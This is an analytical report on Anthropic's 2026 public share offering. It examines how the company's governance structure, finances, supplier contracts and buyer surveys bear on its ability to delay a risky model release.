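Anthropic's Frontier Red Team examines each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that, under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Amodei and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer then have the final say on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on the resulting plans to develop or release the model. Suppose they side with the testers and postpone the release until July.

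An investment fund could propose a resolution demanding the release, but the founders would vote it down. It could campaign against the directors, but the founders' votes decide three seats and the trust controls the rest. The fund could also sue for breach of the duty to balance, since it would own at least $2 million worth of shares. It would almost certainly lose, because it would have to persuade a court that no sensible board of a company with Anthropic's stated purpose would give up $5 billion to avoid helping people attack power grids.

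If the fund thought the trustees had broken their own rules, it would find it much harder to sue. To enforce the trust agreement, an outside shareholder or group must have held at least 10% of the "Non-Trust Voting Shares" continuously for at least a year, and must keep them throughout the litigation. That total excludes the trustees' own shares and the founders' Class F share. Reuters expected Anthropic to list at a value of about $1.5 trillion. Non-voting shares make up around a third of the company, counting only those held by Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own charitable fund. A tenth of the remainder would cost roughly $100 billion, which is 50,000 times the $2 million needed for the other lawsuit. Nobody who first bought shares in the offering could qualify before November 2027.

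The board could still reverse the delay. It supervises management, so a majority of directors could order the release or replace Amodei. The trust could respond by removing directors it had appointed and choosing others who supported the delay.

But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them, which is presumably one purpose of the employees' Class E shares. Some way around the trustees has existed from the start. Lawyers who worked on the trust wrote in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a large enough majority of shareholders could change it, and that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found that an earlier charter set one such threshold at 85% of the general voting power.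 The alternative required, among other things, 75% of most of the voting preferred shares, the kind that early investors typically hold.

Before Anthropic published the trust agreement, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that a few profit-seeking investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might easily reach such a majority. That worry is much weaker now that Amazon and Google hold Class N shares. If Mowshowitz is right, the people who can overrule the trust are those who work at Anthropic. They probably care more about its mission than an investment fund does, but many of them also own a lot of its stock.

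### If the leaders want to go ahead

If Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer reject the testers' advice and plan to release the model in April, shareholders who think this reckless have no more power than shareholders who wanted a release. The founders can defeat their resolutions too, and if they sued, a court would again defer to the board's judgment.

The board could intervene. It has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit rule in the prospectus requiring such decisions to go to the board. OpenAI's safety committee has explicit authority to halt a release. The trust could remove directors who refused to act, but it would have to do so within weeks, and an empty seat or a divided vote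 might prevent that.

The trust has a direct veto in one situation. Suppose Amodei argues that releasing Claude would add little danger because a rival already sells a model that is just as helpful to attackers. If the case for release relies heavily on this kind of argument, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. The veto is sensibly placed, because a developer losing customers to a less careful rival would find this argument especially tempting. But Amodei wouldn't need the trust's approval if he argued instead that Anthropic's safeguards were good enough.

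So the structure protects a chief executive who wants to be careful much better than it restrains one who doesn't. That suits a company whose main threat comes from impatient shareholders. It helps much less if the leaders themselves come to believe that waiting is too risky, and they have several reasons to believe this that are unrelated to votes.

### Pressure without votes

The most obvious reason is that Anthropic will need more money, and investors who can't outvote the founders can still refuse to buy new shares. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand at the time of the filing, according to Mowshowitz, and Zinner reports that it expected to net about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private share sale. But its compute and other commitments came to roughly $900 billion over many years. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique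 structure?* (2026) expected the company to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burned billions of dollars.

A quoted share price gives a daily measure of investors' patience. As Zinner points out, Anthropic's bank balance doesn't change when one investor sells shares to another. But at $83 a share, Anthropic could raise $50 billion by issuing about 600 million new shares, whereas at $50 it would need to issue a billion. A low price therefore makes the same computing power more expensive for existing shareholders, including the founders. Each founder's stake also loses $2.4 billion in value whenever the price falls by $10, although most of that would eventually have gone to charity. Axios suggested that some investors could value the shares less because of Anthropic's public benefit status alone.

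Some suppliers have more specific influence. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%, but none of their shares carried ordinary votes. Both companies also sell Anthropic computing power and build AI models that compete with Claude. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners together bought $26 billion of non-voting shares in the private sale. Five of these seven companies already supplied Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

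Investors' contracts give them rights that their shares don't. Rijo found that Google could make $30 billion of funding depend on whether Anthropic met revenue targets. If a delayed release made Anthropic miss a target, it could lose access to some of this money without a shareholder vote. Outsiders can't tell how long a delay would have to be to cause a miss, because Anthropic blacked out the targets in the contracts it published. The danger is fairly small for now, because only $10 billion of Google's funding was still to come after the private sale. AMD's remaining commitment, up to $2.5 billion, depends on the delivery and use of its chips rather than on revenue.

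Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of debt notes instead of rent. The notes normally carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period" under the agreement. The interest is added to the debt each quarter, so a $1 billion note would grow by about $93 million in its first year at the lower rate and $136 million at the higher one. This debt makes it easier for Anthropic to grow, but Anthropic has to keep growing to pay it off.

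Suppliers won't necessarily use these rights to push for early releases, and Zinner notes that the rights' existence doesn't show that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic. A supplier that is also a rival might even welcome a delay. If a delay cut Anthropic's value by $100 billion, Google would lose $13.4 billion on its stake, but might recover some of that from customers who switched to its Gemini models. Google's position is worrying mainly because nobody outside the two companies can tell which of these interests would outweigh the other.

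Employees may matter more than any supplier. Anthropic pays them partly in shares, so a delay that lowers the share price also lowers their pay, and a rival can offer them more. According to Rijo, employees who leave to join a competitor lose their Class E voting shares, which keeps those votes among people who have chosen to stay. In 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Altman, and had to take him back four days later after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors. Anthropic's employees might instead revolt in favor of safety, since many of them joined because of it. But their own wealth would also be at stake in any vote to overrule the trust.

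### Authority, money and consequences

Sharma, who works on international AI standards, proposes three conditions a company should meet if its safety commitments are to survive commercial pressure. Somebody must have clear authority to pause a release, the company must be able to afford the pause, and anyone who bypasses the rules must face consequences.

Anthropic only partly meets the condition on authority. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer can delay a model, but Sharma also wants companies to specify what evidence triggers a pause, what must change before work restarts and who can override the pause, with the reasons recorded before release. He credits Anthropic with substantive safeguards but asks how disagreements among management, the board and the trust would be resolved, a gap that Frazier also noticed.

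Sharma suggests that finance chiefs model a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. Anthropic had about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments falling due in the twelve months after September 2026, or around $17 billion for an average 90 days. Its cash would cover that several times over. It is harder to estimate how a delay would affect sales and later fundraising, which depends on the accounts.

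The condition on consequences looks weakest. The board can dismiss executives and the trust can replace directors, but those are drastic responses to a single release that may have done no visible harm. Sharma recommends more routine measures, including prompt escalation to a board committee, a plan to correct the problem and known penalties for unauthorized overrides. He also suggests that business customers negotiate for notice when promised protections change and, where possible, the right to leave. This might be the most practical idea of the three, because it would give a large customer a direct way to penalize Anthropic for weakening its safeguards. However, customers would mostly bargain for the protections they need, so this would probably improve everyday reliability more than it would reduce catastrophic risk.

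A more basic objection is that the pledges are voluntary. The Associated Press compares them with Google's old motto, "Don't Be Evil", which appeared in its 2004 prospectus and wasn't legally binding. Anthropic's structure is stronger, because the duty to balance and the trust's right to choose directors have legal force. But the binding parts include little about when Anthropic should hold back a model. The detailed rules are in Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy, which it can change and already has. Defenders could reasonably reply that nobody knew enough in 2023 to write permanent rules for the models of 2026, and that a trustworthy board with discretion is better than a rigid rule. But that would mean the quality of the structure depends almost entirely on the people in it.

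Those people will change. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for one way a company can lose its ethical aims after it goes public. A buyer who cares only about profit offers shareholders more than the ethical company is worth to them. Anthropic is well protected against such a takeover because the founders could reject a bid and the trust would still choose most of the board. When the founders' special share ends, ordinary shareholders will gain real power over the remaining seats. The board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, which will slow any attempt to replace it.

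A slower kind of drift, which requires no hostile bid or change to the charter, is harder to guard against. Trustees choose their own successors, and they might increasingly choose respected people who see a missed revenue target as a failure of management. Directors might approve one more chip contract each year, until Anthropic can no longer afford a three-month delay that it could have afforded in 2026. The lawyers who helped design the trust called it a "modest experiment" in 2023, when Anthropic was far smaller. The company now has hundreds of billions of dollars in future bills, and how much freedom the trustees and founders have depends on whether its sales can cover those bills.

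## Financial accounts: is the business viable, and what would a delay cost?

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue of $33.2 billion covered about 96% of its operating costs, leaving an operating loss of $1.3 billion. These costs include computing power and wages, but not interest, tax or changes in the value of debts. In the first half of 2025, computing alone cost about twice the company's revenue of $1.16 billion, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, fourteen times as much as a year earlier.

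But the improvement has not been steady. The table's unaudited figures come from the amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The first-quarter results are derived from the first-half totals.

| 2026, billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
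|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Computing cost per dollar of revenue | 72 cents | 48 cents | 58 cents |

Anthropic blames the third-quarter loss mainly on the $5.0 billion it spent on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year contracts, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. If short-notice capacity costs just 13% more than long-term capacity, the extra cost equals the whole operating loss. So part of the loss came from demand exceeding Anthropic's plans, which is less worrying than a loss caused by weak demand.

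Anthropic also reports an "adjusted" operating margin, which excludes the donation charge and the shares it gives employees as pay. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that this margin fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third. The 15% figure overstates profitability, because employees would want more cash if they weren't getting shares. Excluding only the donation charge gives a profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. It seems fair to call the company roughly break-even.

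None of these figures is a gross margin, because Anthropic uses its computing capacity for research and training as well as to serve customers. If it stopped training new models, it would presumably look very profitable, but only for a while, since most of its revenue comes from models a few months old.

### The $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but its operating loss was $693 million. Most of the difference comes from how accountants treat convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

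Suppose a fund lends a company $1 billion on a note that it can exchange for 10 million shares, each worth $100 at the time. The share price then rises to $300, which makes the note worth $3 billion. If the company records its notes at current value, it must show a $3 billion debt and book the extra $2 billion as an expense, even though it hasn't paid anyone anything. The debt disappears once the fund takes its shares.

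The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the third quarter. Anthropic lost $23.3 billion, of which $21.9 billion came from revaluing notes and similar promises of shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). These revaluation losses grew because investors thought Anthropic was worth more, so they aren't evidence that the business is failing. Older shareholders did lose out, because the lenders got shares cheaply and everyone else now owns a smaller part of the company.

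Cash is a better measure of how the business is doing. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half, and that it had used about $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised in total. That is remarkably little for building one of the world's leading AI companies. The figure is low partly because most of the computing power Anthropic has agreed to buy hasn't been delivered yet.

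### What the growth figures can prove

Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. If the figure covers all customers and compares one quarter with the same quarter a year before, those older customers brought in about $12.4 billion of the third quarter's $17.0 billion, and new customers brought in about $4.5 billion.

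This is strong evidence for the product claim, because businesses rarely increase their spending ninefold on something that doesn't work. It is weaker evidence about the typical customer. If ten customers each spent $1 million last year, and this year nine spend $2 million and the tenth spends $72 million, retention is 900% even though most customers only doubled their spending.

Customers also don't have to keep spending. Services that charge by use brought in 79% of revenue in the first nine months, and subscriptions made up nearly all the rest. Revenue growth has already slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Cape Fear Advisors note that the third quarter was the first on record in which revenue rose by fewer dollars than in the previous quarter. Price cuts and discounts reduced the increase by about $600 million. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period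 when Anthropic's models were less impressive than its rivals'.

*The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) reports that between 5% and 7% of Anthropic's sales in the first nine months, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. Some outside experts think much of this was distillation, in which a customer uses Claude's answers to train another model. If Anthropic had blocked all these customers in January and its costs had stayed the same, its operating loss for the period would have more than doubled. Blocking them would have cost less than that, because Anthropic was short of computing power and could have sold some of what they used to others.

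### Bills that don't depend on sales

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments differ by more than $160 billion, mainly because they include different contracts. Anthropic left the total blank when it first filed its prospectus in October, so commentators calculated their own. Fried reported that Tomasz Tunguz of the investment firm Theory Ventures reached $637 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reached $750 billion from an earlier draft, but up to $150 billion of that was for deals still under negotiation. Mowshowitz gave a round figure of $800 billion.

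In November Anthropic published its own figure, $895.4 billion, for its purchase contracts and leases, including some signed after September and some leases that haven't begun. Substantially all of it is for computing and infrastructure. About half is due by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed price, which would take the total past $1 trillion.

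Anthropic may never have to pay all of this. About $213.8 billion of it is in contracts that are still cancelable or that depend on conditions, such as a supplier raising the money to build a data center. On the day Anthropic listed, the analyst Nick Patience wrote that Anthropic might end a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda, which had missed a deadline for a lease.

Other contracts are much harder to escape. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, adds up the minimum payments to Google ($121.3 billion), Amazon ($110.0 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion). Anthropic owes these whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it generally has to pay the difference. Zinner explains that Anthropic can leave only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem, though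 it can also drop any part of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft fails to deliver.

The payments due over the next year matter more for viability than the total does. If sales stayed at their third-quarter run-rate of $68 billion a year, the roughly $70 billion due for computing in the twelve months to September 2027 would exceed the company's revenue. To keep computing costs at 58 cents per dollar of revenue, the company needs sales of about $120 billion over that year.

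Cape Fear Advisors projected two paths for those twelve months. In the first, sales keep growing by 47% a quarter and total $193.6 billion, which easily covers Anthropic's contracts. In the second, the growth rate keeps falling as sharply as it did in the third quarter, sales total only $81.7 billion, and the contracts use up 85% of that. So the accounts support the business claim for 2026, but Anthropic has already committed to costs that only a much larger company could pay out of sales.

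### What a 90-day delay would cost

Models released in the previous six months brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue, according to the prospectus. That is over $13.5 billion, but Anthropic would not necessarily lose that much by holding a model back.

It is an upper limit on the sales at stake in one such quarter. If Anthropic had released no new models in those six months, many customers would have gone on using the old ones. A bank that had built its document checks around last winter's Claude would hardly have shut them down because there was no newer version. Anthropic would have lost only the sales from customers who left and from extra work that the older models couldn't do. Delaying a single release would usually cost even less, because other recent models would remain on sale.

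Suppose a delay stops sales growth for 90 days and also loses Anthropic some of the revenue from recent models. Over the same period, the company would owe around $17 billion under its contracts. Its other costs, excluding share-based pay and the donation charge, were about $4.6 billion in the third quarter, so its bills would total roughly $22 billion.

| Share of recent-model revenue lost | Lost sales | Sales left | Gap between sales and bills |
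|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $17.0 billion | $5 billion |
| A quarter | $3.4 billion | $13.6 billion | $8 billion |
| Half | $6.8 billion | $10.2 billion | $12 billion |
| All | $13.6 billion | $3.4 billion | $19 billion |

At the end of September Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, and it could borrow another $14.8 billion. Even if it lost all the revenue from its recent models, a 90-day delay would have used up about 14% of its cash and investments. Anthropic could therefore have afforded a delay of that length without raising money by selling shares to the public.

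It is much harder to put a figure on lost growth. Suppose a delay holds sales at their third-quarter level for one quarter, after which growth resumes exactly as it would have done, only three months late. Applied to the two projections above, this gives very different results for the year:

| Growth without a delay | Sales without a delay | Sales with a delay | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls sharply every quarter | $81.7 billion | $77.8 billion | $4 billion |
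| Stays at 47% a quarter | $193.6 billion | $131.9 billion | $62 billion |

The same three-month delay costs fifteen times as much on the faster path. Anthropic's $131.9 billion would still comfortably cover its contracts and other costs, but its managers would knowingly be giving up $62 billion of sales for a safety benefit that nobody could measure. On the slower path, a delay costs little, but the company would already be drawing on its cash. The founders hoped that commercial success would pay for caution. It does, but it also makes each month of delay more expensive, at least while the company is growing quickly.

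The assumption behind the $62 billion estimate is pessimistic. Anthropic's sales still rose by 47% in the third quarter, when Mowshowitz thought its models had fallen behind, so a late model would probably slow growth rather than stop it. But the calculation leaves out customers who switch to a rival during the delay and never return.

The cost of a delay also depends on what Anthropic delays. If it holds back a finished model, it has already paid for the training and goes without the sales. If it postpones training a new one, it frees computing power to serve customers now. Patience cites a November survey by Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous month, against 37% for ChatGPT. Anthropic could therefore sell at least some of the freed capacity, or rent less computing power at short notice. The loss from postponed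 training would come months later, when the new model wasn't ready.

Anthropic would find it difficult to cut its computing bills during a delay. Zinner describes one large contract that it could end early, under which it rents capacity from Elon Musk's SpaceX for about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. From early 2027 either company can end the contract on 90 days' notice, so a 90-day delay would be over by the time the notice ran out. Ending the contract would make financial sense only if Anthropic expected to need less capacity for much longer. Giving up capacity would also make little sense when preparing for a new model, because customers already find Anthropic's capacity too small.

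### Pressure after the share offering

The share offering made a long pause much easier to afford. On November 17 Anthropic expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A day later it set the price at $83 and increased the number to 980 million, and its banks then used an option to buy 147 million more. The sale raised $93.5 billion, including $91.6 billion for Anthropic, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026). The rest went to existing shareholders who sold stock.

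Together with the private share sale, this would raise cash and investments from their September total to nearly $250 billion, before fees and whatever Anthropic has earned or spent since. The worst case in the 90-day example would use less than 8% of that. Anthropic could also survive a year without sales growth, though it would cost about $20 billion at third-quarter prices and leave the company with larger bills in later years.

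Anthropic now has to publish results every quarter, which is about as long as a 90-day delay. The whole cost of a delay could therefore appear in one report, and readers could compare it with rivals' results for the same months. Nothing in the report would offset that cost, because accounts don't include the value of preventing a disaster. The founders can outvote angry shareholders, but they would still have to explain the figures to employees who own stock and to potential investors and lenders.

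Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicted that public investors would demand predictable growth and profits, and that Anthropic would respond in the near term by making its coding tool, Claude Code, cheaper to run rather than more capable. If that is right, public investors might slow the race for capability a little, a possibility that few people worried about commercial pressure seem to have considered. So far there is little sign of this. Anthropic's computing bill rose 77% in the third quarter, when the company already knew it was about to go public.

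The share price has moved too much to show what investors think of caution. The shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, which valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Within a week they fell below $83, according to Thomas Terrats in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* By December 4 they were about 45% above that, at roughly $120, according to another Fortune report. That was four days after Amodei announced a training delay of at least six weeks in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Investors plainly didn't flee, but the gain of more than $650 billion in about two weeks had many causes.

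### Is this peculiar to Anthropic?

OpenAI is the obvious comparison, but it also began with a safety mission, so comparing the two can't show how a developer without one would fare. In May 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in market value and reported revenue, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026). Anthropic's revenue was then running at $47 billion a year. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI did better in the third quarter, but by December Fortune described OpenAI's revenue growth as reportedly stagnating.

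The run-rate revenue figures are good evidence that a company that talks constantly about the dangers of AI can outsell its best-known rival. But they leave out costs, so they tell us little about which company has the healthier business. The company with lower sales may lose less on each sale.

SpaceX is a more awkward comparison. It was founded to build rockets, but it now has its own AI division and rents out computing power. One customer paid it $5.0 billion in the third quarter, about a third of its revenue, and Cape Fear Advisors cite a Bloomberg report that the customer was Anthropic. In October SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company, which Parekh attributes to its AI business. So a company that was not founded with AI safety in mind is also making money from AI, and much of that money seems to come from Anthropic.

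## Purchase data and buyer surveys: who buys, and do they buy for safety?

Anthropic's accounts show that businesses spend far more on Claude than they did a year ago, but not why they chose it over other models. Outsiders have tried to find out why by counting companies' payments, estimating their budgets and surveying the people who sign the contracts.

### Counting the companies that pay

Ramp supplies American businesses with corporate cards and bill-payment software, so it can see which AI companies they pay. For its AI Index, Ramp (2026) uses transactions from more than 85,000 businesses. It identifies AI products from merchant names and line items on receipts and invoices. A business counts as an Anthropic customer in any month it pays for an Anthropic product, however little it spends.

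In October 2025, 14.3% of these businesses paid Anthropic and 35.8% paid OpenAI (Ramp, *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*). Anthropic's share reached 19.5% in January 2026 (Ramp, *Anthropic's breakout month*). In April, Anthropic led OpenAI for the first time, by 34.4% to 32.3% (Ramp, *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*). By October 2026, Anthropic had 44.8% and OpenAI had 40.6%, according to a newsletter by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

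Part of this rise comes from a change in June to how Ramp tracks large companies' payments. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* put Anthropic at 41% for May, up 2.5 points, and OpenAI at 39.5%, down 0.1. Those changes imply April figures of 38.5% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI under the new method, which would mean OpenAI was still ahead in April and Anthropic passed it in May. The revision added about four points to Anthropic's figure and seven to OpenAI's. Anthropic's lead in October was only about four points, so another revision of that size could erase it.

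A business that pays Anthropic hasn't necessarily rejected OpenAI. In January, 79% of Anthropic's customers on Ramp also paid OpenAI, and each company was losing about 4% of its customers a month. Ramp concluded that Anthropic was growing mainly because OpenAI's customers were adding a second supplier. In October, 56.8% of businesses paid for some kind of AI, so at least 28.6% must still have paid both companies, which is nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's customers.

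Ramp's customers are also unusual. When it launched the index, Ramp (2025) accepted the criticism that its customers are more likely than other businesses to buy AI. In September 2026, 55.9% of Ramp's customers paid for AI. In a representative survey by the US Census Bureau that ended in May, only 19.8% of businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) warns against treating such a gap as an error in either figure, because the two measure different things in different populations.

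The index misses several kinds of purchase. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, notes that it excludes large corporations that manage their expenses through other companies, such as American Express. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* says the index probably undercounts Gemini's business users because Google includes Gemini in its Workspace office software at no extra charge. The index may also undercount Claude's business users, since Ramp would presumably recognize a purchase made through a cloud company only if the bill mentioned Claude. In the first nine months of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon and Google, according to McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*.

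### A few customers supply most of the money

The index counts a florist with one $20 subscription the same as a software company that spends $5 million a month. Yet Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses supply about 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. If 1,000 businesses spent $100 million in those proportions, ten would average $8 million each and the other 990 about $20,000. The adoption rate would depend almost entirely on those 990, though they supply only a fifth of the revenue.

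In October, the 1% of firms that spent the most on AI paid a median of $10,200 per employee per month, while the median firm paid $16.32. Kharazian describes the heavy spenders as mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, and warns that their spending tends to rise and fall together. A fall in venture funding could therefore hurt both AI companies quickly.

Even Ramp has trouble tracking this group from month to month. In September, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that the group's spending per employee fell 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. Fortune (2026) quoted Kharazian calling the new data a "crack in the AI thesis". But Ramp's later table put the August figure at $8,568, above the $7,976 first reported for July. Ramp had warned that late transactions might change the estimate.

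Anthropic's prospectus shows similar concentration. McEachran reports that two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of revenue in 2025, or roughly $550 million apiece. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer exceeded 10%, but the top five together supplied about 25%, or about $8.3 billion, an average of $1.7 billion each.

Anthropic's two large customers of 2025 may have been the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Some investors guessed this, according to a report in The Information that the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI repeats, but nobody has confirmed it. Both tools also offer models from Anthropic's rivals, so their users could switch models without changing tools. If the guess is right, Anthropic's biggest customers could easily have taken their business elsewhere.

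Most other customers can leave easily too. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts that let customers reduce or end their use with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver, less than two months of sales at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic's commitments to suppliers are many times larger, so it has been offering discounts to customers who accept multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

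Because revenue is this concentrated, a survey that counts every buyer equally could find that most care a great deal about a supplier's precautions, while most of the revenue comes from a few hundred engineering companies that care about something else.

### Estimates from companies with a stake

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures tries to measure spending directly. In its report *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, published in November, Anthropic's share of companies' API spending rose from 40% to 55% in a year, OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31%, and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. These figures exclude ordinary chatbot subscriptions.

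Menlo's figures are estimates that depend partly on its judgment about what to include. In the previous edition, Menlo Ventures (2025) counted spending on models, training, AI infrastructure and applications, but left out chips, the cost of running models on cloud services, and AI features in existing software. For its mid-2025 market shares, it surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at start-ups and larger companies. Menlo has also invested in Anthropic several times (TechBriefly, 2025). Its website showed readers of the 2026 report a banner congratulating Anthropic on its share offering, "From your partners at Menlo Ventures".

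The venture capital firm a16z, an investor in OpenAI, got nearly the opposite result. In January 2026 it published a survey of 100 executives at large companies, most of which had revenue above $1 billion. OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*). Menlo's starting figures, which put Anthropic ahead by 40% to 27%, date from around the same time, so each firm's figures showed the company it had invested in ahead.

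The two firms surveyed different groups of companies. Wang and colleagues excluded AI coding start-ups, which were among the heaviest users of Claude, whereas Menlo's surveys have included start-ups. A separate panel of about 1,000 medium-sized and large companies, run by the data firm Yipit, also showed OpenAI well ahead at the time, with about 85% of the companies using OpenAI and nearly 55% using Anthropic. It seems likely that both investors were roughly right about the companies they studied, and that each chose a group in which the company it had backed did well.

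Menlo's newer figures have some independent support. Among businesses that use Ramp's tool for managing AI bills, Anthropic received 60.5% of spending on tokens (the units of text by which developers charge) in the week ending October 23, and OpenAI received 35.1%. But four weeks earlier the shares were 51.3% and 44.2%, so Anthropic's share changed in a month by more than half the change Menlo reported for the whole year.

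### Paying for a model and building on it

The technology news site VentureBeat surveys companies about the platforms they use to run AI agents. These agents can read files, query databases and send messages, and the platform controls what runs when and what each agent may access. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that in August, 17 of the 45 surveyed companies that used Anthropic's platform (38%) made it their primary one, compared with 52 of the 75 that used OpenAI's (69%).

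These samples are small. If VentureBeat had chosen the companies at random, the true rates would probably lie between 24% and 52% for Anthropic and between 59% and 80% for OpenAI, a gap too large to attribute to chance. But respondents volunteered, and they came disproportionately from medium-sized companies outside the technology industry. The leading platform also changed as the sample changed. Microsoft led in the April–May survey, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August. Marshall calls the August figures a snapshot, not a trend.

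Anthropic did better when VentureBeat asked about the next year. Of the 121 companies that named platforms they were considering, 36 named Anthropic's and 41 named OpenAI's. Anthropic had more potential customers relative to its current users than any other widely used platform.

Ramp, Menlo and VentureBeat can all be right. In a hypothetical group of ten companies, one is a software company that spends $5 million a year on Claude and runs its agents on Anthropic's platform. Eight others each spend $100,000 a year to run their agents on OpenAI's platform and another $20,000 for their programmers to use Claude. The tenth buys no AI.

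Anthropic leads OpenAI by nine customers to eight on Ramp's measure, and it receives 87% of the spending, which is what Menlo measures. But Anthropic is the primary platform for only one of its nine customers, while OpenAI is the primary platform for all eight of its own. An investor in Anthropic would cite the share of spending, and an investor in OpenAI would cite the number of customers using each company as their primary platform.

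The real surveys differ further because they cover different companies in different months. Marshall notes that two of Ramp's own measures disagreed in September, when OpenAI's Astra model overtook Anthropic's Fable in spending but the most recent adoption figures had more businesses paying Anthropic than OpenAI. All of these measures support the product claim, since many businesses pay for Claude and the heaviest users pay a great deal, but none of them covers why businesses buy it.

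### What buyers say they want

Several surveys cover what matters to buyers when they choose an AI supplier. In its 2024 survey, Menlo asked why companies had switched models (quoted in Willison, 2024). Futurum Group asked 876 decision-makers how they select AI vendors. In Gartner's informal poll, *When you evaluate AI software vendors, what is your top priority*, 70 people could each choose one answer and were told to ignore cost.

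| Survey | Capability or expertise | Privacy, security or safety | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, 2024 | Performance 42%, new capabilities 41% | 46% | 44% |
| Futurum Group | Expertise with AI 52% | 51% | 45% |
| Gartner | Performance and accuracy 36% | 23% | Not an option |

Menlo's survey is the most encouraging for a safety-focused developer, because "security and safety" came first. However, it led price by only two points, and the category combines very different worries. A hospital that wants to protect patients' records from hackers would give the same answer as one that worries about engineered pandemics, and the first kind is surely much more common.

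Futurum and Gartner asked about privacy and security, which protect the buyer. Gartner's other options were integration with existing systems (29%), scalability (7%) and the vendor's history of AI development (4%). Respondents could choose the supplier's precautions against catastrophe only by writing them in under "other", which got 1%. These surveys therefore can't show that buyers are indifferent to catastrophic risk, but they suggest that people who write buyer surveys don't expect that risk to affect a purchase.

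In a survey by the software company Salesforce, technology chiefs' greatest fear about AI was data security and privacy, followed by a lack of trustworthy data. Salesforce sells data-management products, so it had a commercial interest in the subject. But the result agrees with the other surveys and with the economic models, which predict that customers will pay to avoid their own losses.

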